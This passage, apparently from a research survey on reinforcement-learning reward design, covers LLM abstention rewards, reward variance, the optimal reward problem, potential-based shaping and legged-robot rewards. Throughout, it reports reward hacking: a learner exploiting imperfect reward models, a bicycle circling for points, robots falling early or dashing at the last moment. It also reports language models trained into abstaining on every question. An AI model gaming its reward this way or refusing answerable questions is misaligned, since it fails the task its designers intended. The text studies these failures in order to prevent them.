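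Other results are less encouraging. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained the same Llama model on questions that people had typed into a search engine, this time without retrieved documents. A reward for correct answers alone produced 56.3% correct and 43.7% wrong. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 produced 34.9% correct, 11.5% wrong and 53.6% abstentions. Correct minus wrong still rose, from 12.6 to 23.4 points, but the model answered fewer questions correctly than before training (38.7%). With smaller batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. All its responses then earned the same reward, so it stopped learning.

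Gao and colleagues trace this to the early stages of training, when many groups of sampled answers contain only errors and abstentions. Suppose seven of eight answers are wrong and one is an abstention. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the abstention gets an advantage of about 2.6 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The model learns to abstain before it has had much chance to find the correct answer.

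### Why a correct penalty can silence a model

The next explanation applies even without this normalisation. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on the easy half of its questions and a 20% chance on the hard half. A correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and not answering earns 0. Answering then earns an average of 0.6 points on easy questions and −2.2 on hard ones. A model that always answers averages −0.8 across all questions, one that never answers averages 0, and one that answers only the easy questions averages 0.3. Lowering the overall tendency to answer raises the average reward from −0.8 towards 0, so the training curve seems to show progress while the model is learning to stop answering.

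Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analyse why the model may then stay silent. Let p be the probability of answering a question, v its log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and v₀ the log-odds in the reference model. The gradient with respect to v is

p(1 − p) · [expected score from answering − β(v − v₀)]

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the KL penalty, and p(1 − p) multiplies both. When p has fallen to 0.001, the incentive to answer easy questions and the pull back towards the reference model are each about a thousandth of their terms in the brackets. If every question had its own parameter, training would not reduce answers to the easy ones, because their expected score was positive all along. In a network, questions share parameters, so negative scores on hard questions can also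 make the model answer easy ones less often.

They tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 500 questions that it could answer. In all three runs, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a seven-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as fast, gave almost no answers for roughly 6,000 steps, and then recovered, although its average probability of answering ended at only 0.65.

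Che and colleagues deliberately chose a mixture of questions on which always answering would lose points. They also made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, and all their models came from one family. Always answering may not have lost points on Wei and colleagues' training questions, which would explain their better results. To check whether it would lose points, a designer can estimate how often the starting model is right on the training questions. If that share is below t, the model can raise its average reward by refusing everything.

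Normalisation can also change the threshold. If a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one answer, the answer has an advantage of 2.6 if it is correct and −2.6 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. The model is then trained as if the penalty for an error were 1 point. If the designer's threshold is 0.75, a model that is 60% sure should abstain, but when it rarely answers, these updates push it to answer more often. Che and colleagues show that how often the model answers can settle at a level that depends on the group size instead of the penalty.

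### Keeping the model from refusing everything

Some researchers adjust the reward to what the model can do. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a model that searches for information earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Abstaining earns 1 minus the model's estimated chance of being right on that question, so answering has the higher expected reward when that chance is above 50%. During training, the scheme lowers the reward for abstaining if the model abstains too often and raises it if the model abstains too rarely.

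Gao and colleagues instead check whether each group of attempts at a question includes a correct answer. If it does, they penalise abstentions as heavily as errors; otherwise, they reward abstentions. They first train with this reward on half the questions and a reward for correct answers alone on the other half, then use the group-based reward on all the questions. The final model answered 42.7% correctly and 16.7% wrongly, a difference of 26.0 points, compared with 23.4 for the fixed rewards. A drawback is that there is no longer a clear confidence threshold for abstaining. If a model has a one in ten chance of being right, eight attempts will include a correct answer 57% of the time, and the reward then discourages abstaining on a question the model nearly always gets wrong. The mixture in the first stage also matters, because when they used only the reward for correct answers, the model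 stopped abstaining altogether. It never relearned to abstain because it no longer sampled any abstentions to reinforce.

Che and colleagues take the choice to abstain out of training. Their model answers every question and a separate output gives its confidence q̂ that the answer is correct. With Y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − q̂)²

The squared term is the *Brier score*, which is best on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. After training, the designer chooses a confidence threshold and withholds answers below it, and can change the threshold without retraining.

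The weight α has to be large enough that a model cannot gain by answering hard questions worse. With α = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence has an expected reward of 0.79, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% gets 1. Che and colleagues show that any α above 1 removes the incentive to answer worse at every confidence level. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives nearly the same reward by averaging the threshold rewards over many values of t. Its correctness term has a weight of exactly 1. Che and colleagues find that at this weight, training can still stall if a model is always wrong and reports 0% confidence.

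In the experiments with the smaller model, the share of questions on which its confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. Confidence was read from the network's internal activity, so it remains open whether a model that states its confidence in words would do as well.

### Gaps among the outputs the learner produces

Even when the sizes reflect people's exchange rates, the learner may make little progress if the outputs it currently produces earn almost the same reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this by **reward variance**, the variance of the reward over outputs sampled from the current policy. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independent samples:

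Var(r) = ½ · E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

In the earlier example, a model gives excellent answers to a hard question with probability 0.0001, decent ones with probability 0.30 and useless ones otherwise. With rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the variance of the reward is about 0.10. If the designer reduces the reward for decent answers to 0.01, the order and range of the rewards stay the same, but the variance falls to 0.00012. In the simplified learner with one parameter for each kind of answer, the first step towards decent answers becomes about seventy times smaller. The large gap in reward between excellent and decent answers hardly helps, because the learner almost never samples an excellent one.

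Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time that policy gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to the reward's variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the bound ten times larger. This holds however accurately the reward ranks outputs. They also prove that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can lead to arbitrarily slower progress than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. In the proof, the inaccurate model gives one good output a much higher reward than everything else, so the result does not justify preferring inaccurate rewards in general.

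The researchers used one large reward model to stand in for people's true preferences and trained five others to imitate it. The imitations correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the starting model's outputs. Another reward function kept the true order but made the gaps between rewards smaller. After adjusting all of them to the same scale, the researchers used each to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The reward with smaller gaps had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the imitations, and training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the imitations raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself.

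This advantage did not last with longer training. Under the imitations, the true reward stopped rising earlier and sometimes fell, which is reward hacking. In another set of experiments, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the true reward. A designer needs rewards that are both far enough apart and in the right order, and accuracy matters more as training goes on.

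Reward variance also depends on the starting model. Rewards of 1, 0.01 and 0 would work well for a model that already gives excellent answers half the time, because it would often produce outputs on both sides of the large gap. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed from one language model to another. A designer should therefore sample from the model that will be trained, score the samples with the draft reward, and check the gaps between scores for each prompt separately.

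Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, and designers often have to keep rewards within a fixed range for training to be stable. Fitting one very large penalty into that range shrinks the differences between the other rewards. If the designer rescales the grid's rewards of −100, −0.1 and 0 to lie between −1 and 0, the rewards for the goal and the background differ by only 0.001. Zhou and colleagues ran into this problem when they extended their rule to several tiers, such as a series of subgoals on the way to the goal. Each tier's reward has to be below 1/(1 − γ) times the reward of the tier above. With γ = 0.99 and five tiers, the lowest reward in their example is −5,050,505, and after rescaling, the rewards of the top two tiers differ by about one millionth.

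They used γ = 0.5 in their experiments with neural networks to keep the gaps larger. Even so, in a task where a robot had to navigate four rooms, learning was fastest with five tiers and slower with seven or nine. They suspect the rescaled rewards had become too close together. If people's exchange rates require gaps this uneven, the designer can keep those rates for judging the finished policy and train on a different reward.

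## When the training reward should differ from the designer's objective

Designers usually use the same reward function to judge the finished policy and to train the learner. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, argues that a designer can often do better with a separate function for each. In one of his examples, the designer wants a chess program to win as often as possible. The designer could reward it only for winning, but a single reward at the end of a long game gives an untrained program little to learn from. An extra reward for taking the opponent's queen may help, even though the designer doesn't care about taking queens for its own sake.

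When the designer's objective and the training reward are separate, the objective specifies how outcomes rank and how much of one is worth giving up for another. The training reward only has to lead a particular learner to a policy that does well on that objective, so a reward that ranks some policies wrongly can still be better to train on than the objective itself.

### Choosing a reward by its results

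Sorg states the designer's choice as the *optimal reward problem*:

R* = arg max E[U(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩], over all R in 𝓡

Here G(R) is the learner when it trains on reward R, M is its environment, and h is the resulting history, including the learner's early mistakes. U(h) is the value of that history under the designer's objective, and 𝓡 is the set of rewards the designer is willing to try. R* doesn't have to resemble the objective, but if 𝓡 includes the objective, training on R* can't do worse than training on the objective, because the designer could always choose that.

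Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, first posed the problem to explain the rewards built into animals, where evolution is the designer and fitness is the objective. In one of their simulations, an animal lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty animal can't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each of which gave a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 to an animal that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry, so it penalised thirst by 0.04 even though the objective ignores thirst. Every reward that beat the best one based only on food penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some rewards favoured not being thirsty so strongly that the animal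 drank far more and gained less fitness.

The search is expensive, because every candidate needs its own training runs. It also needs an objective that the designer can measure.

### A bird that cannot see its food

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) provides the clearest evidence for separating the two rewards. A simulated bird lives among three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at its far end. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's objective is one point for each worm the bird eats.

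The bird can plan any number of steps ahead, using a model of the world that it learns from experience. But it sees the worm only when standing on it, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked. The researchers searched for the best training reward for this bird and compared the results with those of a bird that acts at random and one that plans using memory. The table gives averages over 200 runs of 200,000 steps, with worm counts calculated from the rates.

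| Bird | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, trained on the objective | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| No memory, best training reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| With memory | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

Training on the objective produced a bird that did about 700 times worse than one acting at random. This is probably because, after the bird's first meal, its model predicts some chance of finding a worm in the corridor where it ate and perhaps none anywhere else. The bird therefore keeps returning to that corridor, which is the only one certain to be empty and will stay empty until the bird eats somewhere else.

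The best training reward added a bonus for actions that the bird had not taken recently:

0.147 · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action after one step earns no bonus, after two steps about 0.49, and after ten about 0.89. A corridor the bird has just searched therefore becomes unattractive for a while, and the bird moves on to another. The bonus does part of the work of the missing memory. It also never fades, which suits a task where the food keeps moving.

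This reward poorly represents what the designer wants. A worm adds 0.147, while an action the bird has not taken for a long time earns nearly 0.989 whether or not it leads to food. The designer can still use this reward because they compare birds by worm count, not by training reward.

### When better planning removes the benefit

In a separate experiment, the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Eight steps were enough to reach a worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best combination of the worm reward and the recency bonus at each planning depth from 0 to 9.

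At depth 0 the bird acted at random whatever the reward, so changing the reward made no difference. At depths 8 and 9 the objective already produced the best possible behaviour. At the depths in between, the bonus helped a lot, and at some of them it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the benefit of a separate training reward shrinks as the available learners approach an unlimited one.

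Which bonus helps also depends on the learner's weakness. In another environment, the bird's sensors couldn't distinguish the two cells of a dark room on its way to food. A bird trained on the objective kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best training reward penalised the bird for visiting places where its predictions kept failing, so it walked around the room. It ate 0.0895 worms per step, while the bird trained on the objective ate 0.0138. The most a bird can eat while avoiding the room is 0.0903 worms per step.

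### Shaping that keeps the ranking

Potential-based shaping, one of the changes that leave the ranking intact, can also guide the learner. It comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The number Φ(s), called the *potential*, is typically higher for situations closer to success, and each move from s to s′ adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Over an episode of T steps, with later rewards discounted as usual, the additions come to

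[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)]

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on. What remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the first term disappears and the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy from that start therefore gains or loses the same amount, whatever route it takes and however often it fails, so the whole ranking of policies stays the same.

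The argument holds only if Φ depends on the situation alone and stays fixed, and the γ in the formula is the one that discounts the rewards. In a task that never ends, γ must also be below 1 and Φ must be bounded, so that γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. If a time limit cuts a training episode off at step T and the robot keeps the potential it has built up, policies that leave it in a high-potential place at the cut-off gain an advantage. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

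The best-known failure of this kind comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained a learner to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. As researchers usually tell the story, an early version of the reward gave points for riding towards the goal and subtracted none for riding away, and the bicycle learned to ride in circles. If the goal is far off and each metre of approach earns one point, a circle 20 metres across earns about 20 points a lap for as long as the bicycle stays upright. If the reward is instead the change in Φ, where Φ is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting, the bicycle gains about 20 points on one half of the lap and loses them on the other.

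### Which learners shaping can help

Shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies, so it can help a learner only if something other than the ranking causes it to fall short. For the delivery robot that got stuck in the depot, suppose there is no discounting and Φ is 1.5 times the number of stretches the robot has covered, out of ten, and 0 once the episode has ended.

A robot that plans only five stretches ahead stays put without shaping. Shaping adds 7.5 in reward over those stretches, which outweighs the 2.5 penalty for battery use, so the robot sets off.

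The robot that learns by policy gradient, carrying on with probability p at each stretch, gets no such help. With shaping, a robot that gives up after six stretches has collected 9 extra points and loses all 9 when the episode ends. Every value of p has the same expected return as before, so at p = 0.5 the gradient still favours returning to the depot. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that potential-based shaping never changes the expected policy gradient and can make estimates of it noisier. The shaping rewards from state s onwards sum to −Φ(s), which is fixed before the robot chooses its action. Subtracting Φ(s) can reduce noise if it is close to the average return from s, but adds noise if it is a bad estimate of that return.

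Potential-based shaping can help learners that store an estimate of the return from each action. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping the reward has the same effect on such a learner's updates as setting its initial estimates to the potential, so a good potential gives it a head start.

Shaping could not have helped the bird with hidden food. The bird already planned without limit. A potential defined on the situations it can distinguish would have added the same amount to the value of every plan, so the bird would have kept visiting the same empty corridor. The recency bonus worked because it changed how the plans ranked. Sorg's thesis concludes more generally that the best shaping reward is worse than the best unrestricted reward for some learners and environments.

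### Rewards that speed up learning

Rewards can have the same best policy and still differ in how quickly a learner finds it. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) drew about ten million random rewards for the textbook grid with the lava cell. They trained a Q-learner, which estimates the return from each action, for 10,000 steps on each of the about 5,000 rewards that made a chosen target policy optimal. The number of steps on which the learner's preferred action matched the target policy varied widely from reward to reward.

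They explain much of the variation with two quantities. The first is the *action gap*, the difference in return between the best action and the next best. A larger gap is easier to detect when the learner's estimates are still rough. The second, which they call the *subjective discount*, is the lowest discount factor at which the target policy is still optimal. If it is very low, the learner can find the right action with little look-ahead.

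Two rewards can make the same policy optimal and still differ greatly in the gap between the best action and a wasted step. In a corridor of 60 cells, with the goal at the far end and γ = 0.95, they can differ by a factor of twenty. If the goal earns 1 and everything else 0, the goal is worth about 0.0485 from the starting cell, and wasting a step there loses 5% of that, or 0.0024. If each step earns −1 instead, wasting a step adds one more penalty at the end of the trip, which lowers the value at the start by 0.0485.

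The step penalty also helps the learner explore. When all estimates start at zero, a learner rewarded only at the goal has to find it by chance. With a step penalty, each action it tries starts to look worse than the untried ones, so it tries those next. Sowerby and colleagues cite an older analysis by Koenig and Simmons, in which the time to learn a good policy can grow exponentially with the number of situations under the goal reward, but only in proportion to the square of that number under the step penalty.

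Adding rewards along the way doesn't always speed up learning. When Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal every three cells and gave each the same small advantage over ordinary cells, learning was slower than with no subgoals. Rewards that rose towards the goal made learning faster.

A linear program much like the one for rankings can find good rewards systematically. It finds the rewards between −1 and 1 that give the largest action gap, both at the real discount factor and at a lower one. On the textbook grid, the program's reward led to 88,364 correct actions in 100,000 steps, against 83,666 for the grid's usual reward. This is a modest gain on a tiny problem, and the designer must already know the target policy. Learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount rather than the lowest possible one.

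Sowerby and colleagues call a reward correct if it makes the target policy optimal, so Reward 2 from the opening delivery example would count as correct. A designer who expects training to stop early can extend their linear program with constraints that rank the other policies, since both sets of constraints are linear in the rewards. The action gap may then be smaller, but a learner that stops early is less likely to end up with a bad policy.

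### Learning the guiding reward

A designer can let an algorithm adjust the guiding reward instead of fixing it by hand. Gupta and colleagues start from the objective and an extra reward based on the designer's ideas about how to do the task. Their method, BARFI, learns how much weight to give each in different situations. It also learns a correction term. An inner learner trains on the combined reward until it settles on a policy. An outer process scores that policy on the objective alone, calculates how a small change in the reward would have moved the policy, and changes the reward to raise the score. It also favours rewards that work with a low discount factor, because they give quicker feedback.

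BARFI was tested on two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. The hints gave a bonus for copying a good policy, for copying a bad one, or, in one version of the car task, for high speed, which helps only partly. The table compares BARFI with adding the hint directly to the reward and with applying the shaping formula to the hint. The best scores are about 500 for the pole and 1 for the car.

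| Use of the hint | Pole, good hint | Pole, bad hint | Car, good hint | Car, partly useful hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added directly | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Shaping formula | 9.0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The formula made the good pole hint harmful because the hint depended on the action, which breaks a condition of the proof. If a correct action earns a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.99, two correct actions in a row add 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the learner is penalized slightly each time it follows one correct action with another. These results are therefore not evidence against shaping that meets the condition.

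BARFI was the best method or close to it in every column, which matters when the designer doesn't know whether a hint is good. In a grid task with 100 points for the goal and a hint worth 50 for entering the centre cell, a learner could gain by entering the centre repeatedly. BARFI learned to penalise entering it instead. But the method assumes that the inner learner settles on a policy for each reward, and the outer process optimises the objective exactly as written. If the objective contains a mistake, the search over rewards will favour policies that exploit it.

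Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, develops three further methods, which differ in what the designer has to know. In one, an expert who knows the optimal policy writes a reward once, before training starts. The best potential for this purpose is the optimal return V(s) from each situation. Without discounting, the shaped reward for a step is then

r + V(s′) − V(s)

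which is zero for a best action and negative for any other when actions have predictable effects. This is the regret of the step with its sign reversed. The learner only has to avoid immediate losses, so it needs no look-ahead. The drawback is that nearly every situation gets its own number, which makes the reward hard for a person to read or check. Devidze's method therefore limits how many situations can have a reward and looks for the most informative reward within that limit. It guarantees only that the new reward's best policies are also best under the original, which leaves the order of the others open.

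In a second method, the expert watches the learner's current policy and rewrites the reward as the policy improves. In the third, which needs no expert, the learner adjusts its own guiding reward during training and adds bonuses for exploring, so it has something to learn from before it first earns the real reward. An expert who knows the optimal policy could often program it directly, so the first two methods make most sense when the learner is a person, as in an educational game, or when demonstrations alone don't teach the skill.

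### When a better learner uses the same reward

A reward chosen for one learner may not work well for another. Sorg shows that the best choice can change abruptly with the length of training. In his simulation, a creature gets 0.04 points for eating a worm and 1 point for eating a fish, but to catch a fish it has to carry a worm there without eating it on the way. For runs of up to 25,000 steps, the best training reward led the creature to live on worms. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward led it to catch fish, because it had enough time to learn how and still benefit from it.

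If a designer had tuned the reward on runs of 25,000 steps and then used it for longer runs, the creature would have kept eating worms at 0.04 points a step, and the training curve would have looked normal throughout.

A more capable learner can cause the same problem. If the bird in the corridors had a memory, the objective alone would be enough as its reward. The recency reward would give it a reason to bump into walls it hadn't bumped into lately, since each such action earns up to 0.989 and a worm adds only 0.147. Sorg and colleagues did not train a bird with memory on this reward, so the size of the loss is unknown, but the policy that maximises the reward is clearly not the one the designer wants. Hubinger's habit of looking at the optimum would give useful warning here.

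Other guiding rewards transfer better between learners. In an experiment with a two-jointed arm that has to swing its tip above a line, Sorg and colleagues varied how finely the learner could distinguish the arm's positions. Nearly the same reward, the height of the tip minus 0.1 per step, was best at every level of detail, although it gave no benefit at the coarsest. I expect rewards that measure progress towards the goal, as height does, to remain useful after an upgrade more often than rewards that make up for a defect in one learner, as the recency bonus does. However, two small experiments are thin support for a general rule.

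A separate training reward is worth most when the learner has a known weakness that the designer can't remove, and when someone can repeat the search for a reward each time the learner changes. Each search should include the designer's objective as a candidate. If the objective does as well as the tuned reward, there is no reason to keep accepting the tuned reward's mistakes. Ordinary shaping is better where it is enough, because a stronger learner can't exploit it.

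Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, try to extend that safety to bonuses for exploration. They warn that more powerful algorithms may get better at finding behaviour that raises a bonus at the expense of the real reward. They propose a potential that depends on everything the learner has experienced so far, such as the number of different places it has visited. Each place raises this potential only on the first visit, so once the learner has visited every place, the additions to the reward no longer depend on what it does. They prove that if such a potential never falls and has an upper limit, no policy the learner finally settles on can gain from the bonus at the expense of the real reward.

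This kind of bonus would do little for the hidden-food bird, because the bird would soon have visited every cell and the bonus would stop guiding it while the worms kept moving. The designer would have to either keep a lasting bonus and accept its risk, or give the bird a memory and train it with worms as the reward.

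## Worked example: a robot that has to walk

A robot that is learning to walk can fail in many ways, and some failures earn more reward than a clumsy attempt at walking. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 control steps, later rewards count in full, and the reward for each step is

speed − w · effort

where w is the weight that the designer puts on effort. The designer expects four kinds of policy. The figures in the table are illustrative and don't come from a real robot.

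| Policy | Speed | Effort | Steps | Return, w = 1 | Return, w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trotting | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,380 |
| Shuffling | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1,000 | −200 | 200 |
| Standing | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Falling forwards | 1.0 | 0.3 | 20 | 14 | about 19 |

The designer ranks the policies in the order of the table, with falling last because it can break the robot. Trotting has the highest return with both weights. But with w = 1, shuffling has the lowest return of the four, so a learner that has found shuffling but not trotting can raise its return by moving less and less until it stands still, or by falling over early. With w = 0.2, a learner that goes from standing to shuffling to trotting increases its return at each stage. The designer can't tell from the four returns whether every small change along the way also raises the return, and still has to train the robot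 to find out.

Shuffling has a return of 300 − 500w and falling has a return of 20 − 6w, so shuffling beats standing when w is below 0.6 and falling beats it when w is below about 3.3. If a designer raised w to 3 to protect the motors, falling would be the best of the four policies, with a return of 2, compared with 0 for standing and −300 for trotting.

Lowering the weight therefore ranks shuffling correctly but still ranks falling above standing. At w = 0.2, a penalty of more than 19 for falling corrects this, but it may still allow too much risk. Suppose a policy trots through some episodes and falls after 20 steps in the rest. With a penalty of 50, it has a higher return than safe shuffling even if it falls in 83% of episodes. If the designer will accept falls in at most 10% of episodes, the penalty has to be about 10,400. As with the driving penalties, such a large penalty could teach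 a policy early in training not to move, so the designer may want a smaller one for training.

### Raising the penalties during training

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, faced the same choice between two bad weights. They trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 32 kg, in simulation. Low penalties on joint torque and speed produced unnatural movements, and high ones produced a robot that stood still. They therefore started the penalties at 0.3 of their final size and raised them after each update of the policy by the rule

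k ← k^0.997

where k is the current fraction of the full penalty. The terms for the objective itself, such as following speed commands, kept their full weight throughout. Under this rule k reaches about 0.77 after 500 updates and 0.94 after 1,000.

If the effort weight followed this schedule up to w = 1, shuffling would start with a return of 150 and fall below the return for standing after about 285 updates. A learner that had found trotting by then would keep it, because trotting's return stays far higher. A slower learner could still revert to standing. Hwangbo and colleagues advise choosing the starting fraction by watching the first hundred updates for a tendency to stand still.

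The real robot followed speed commands with an average error of 0.143 metres per second, against 0.231 for the best existing controller, and used less torque. With a second policy, trained for speed, the robot ran at 1.5 metres per second, beating its previous record of 1.2. These comparisons are with a hand-designed controller, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the penalty schedule.

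A schedule can also follow the robot's ability instead of the number of updates. In *GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to make contact with chosen points, the penalties start at zero and grow with the difficulty level. A robot moves up a level if it completes at least ten stages in an episode, and down a level if it completes fewer than five. An episode also ends if the robot makes no progress for eight seconds, which limits the reward it can collect by standing still. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) has a second learner adjust the weights of the extra reward terms as the robot improves. This method did better than rewards written by experts, but the tests involved driving through confined spaces and over rough ground, so they don't show that it would help a robot to walk.

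### Keeping a fall from paying

When w = 1, falling beats shuffling because it ends the episode before the robot loses more reward. One remedy is to give the robot a small reward for every step it survives. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) gave a simulated four-legged robot 0.05 per step because otherwise the policy might learn to end episodes as quickly as possible. In the example, this bonus ranks standing above falling, but shuffling still ranks last because standing earns the same bonus.

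A survival bonus can also make a learner too cautious. A robot can collect the full bonus by standing still, and it loses the bonus for the rest of the episode if it tries a faster step and falls. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple Random Search Provides a Competitive Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, found that such bonuses could lead simulated robots to stand still for all 1,000 steps, so they trained without the bonuses.

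Designers can instead subtract points for a fall. *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation* (2024) describes a reward made up of costs, which subtracts a further 200 when the robot falls or fails in a similar way. The large penalty improved both the task reward and the policy's robustness. Without it, learning could get stuck in a local optimum. In the example with w = 1, a penalty of 200 would not quite be enough, because falling would still have a higher return (−186) than shuffling (−200).

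Many roboticists replace a negative total reward with zero at each step. The robot then can't lose reward by staying in the episode, so it has no losses to avoid by ending the episode early. The practice is associated with the training code released with *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021), although the article doesn't discuss it. LeggedGym-Ex, a later framework based on that code, turns the option on by default in its settings file, *legged_robot_config.py*. *SafeExplorer* (2026) also uses a floor of zero for Go1, a small four-legged robot.

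Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, keep the reward positive by multiplication. They were concerned that a robot might abandon its task or end the episode early if penalties outweighed the reward for the task. Their reward is

r_task · exp(0.02 · r_aux)

where r_task is the reward for following speed commands and r_aux is the sum of the penalties, which is negative. Progress always earns something, and it earns more when the robot moves well. For the example, a simple version is speed · exp(−effort). The table applies each remedy to the reward with w = 1, except that the last column uses this multiplied version.

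| Policy | No remedy | Bonus of 0.05 | Fall penalty of 200 | Floor at zero | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trotting | 900 | 950 | 900 | 900 | 823 |
| Shuffling | −200 | −150 | −200 | 0 | 182 |
| Standing | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falling forwards | 14 | 15 | −186 | 14 | 15 |

No column matches the designer's order completely. The multiplied reward comes closest, and it would match if falling carried an extra penalty of more than 15. With the floor, falling still ranks above standing because the robot earns 0.7 a step while falling. The floor also hides differences between bad gaits, since a slightly less wasteful shuffle still earns zero.

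Both the floor and the multiplication have a loophole. Suppose a robot alternates between a violent push-off, with speed 0 and effort 5, and a glide, with speed 2 and effort 0.1. The plain reward gives the pair −5 + 1.9 = −3.1. With a floor, the push-off scores 0 and the pair scores 1.9, or 0.95 per step, more than the 0.9 for trotting. The multiplied reward also gives the push-off 0, so the pair averages about 0.90 per step, compared with 0.82 for trotting. A designer who uses either method should therefore track peak effort separately from the reward.

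Designers can also cap a single penalty. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) explains why this helped with a two-link pendulum and a robot arm. Many learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict returns by minimising its squared errors. If the reward penalises the square of speed, a movement ten times as fast has a penalty 100 times as large, and if the critic's error grows in proportion, its squared error is 10,000 times as large. Capping the penalty stops a few very fast movements from dominating the critic's training. Neither machine walks, and part of the evidence comes from runs with a single random seed.

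### High scores for the wrong movement

Some policies neither stand still nor fall, but still aren't what the designer wanted. Mania and colleagues trained simulated humanoids that scored well above the usual mark for success while hopping on one leg, walking backwards or spinning. Their reward depended on forward speed, effort and staying upright, but not on which way the body faced. These gaits are failures only if the designer cares about something the reward left out, such as keeping a camera pointed forwards.

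The same reward can also fail to distinguish between gaits whose differences matter later. Margolis and Agrawal point out that a robot can cross flat ground equally well with its body low or with high steps. Only the low gait lets it pass under obstacles, and only the high-stepping one lets it climb stairs. A designer who cares about stairs has to include them in the ranking even if the robot trains only on flat ground. Margolis and Agrawal trained one policy with adjustable settings for gait, posture and foot height, so that an operator could choose among the behaviours after training.

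The illustrative reward has another gap, because it counts speed in any direction. A robot that trots in circles would earn the same 900 as one that crosses a field. osrbot's *Design Notes*, from a small open-source walking project, describe a similar reward that measured speed along the robot's own forward axis, so a policy could appear to advance while turning on the spot or in a loop. The project added a penalty for turning. The bicycle that earned points for riding towards its goal circled for a related reason.

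Timing can cause trouble even when the reward measures the right result. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) gave a robot its main reward at the end of the episode for reaching a target, and subtracted small penalties for movement along the way. The robot learned to wait and then dash for the target at the last moment, because discounting makes later penalties count for less, while the final reward arrives at the same time no matter when the robot sets off. With γ = 0.99, delaying the same walk by 500 steps reduces its discounted penalties to less than 1% of what they would have been. The researchers added a penalty for stalling.

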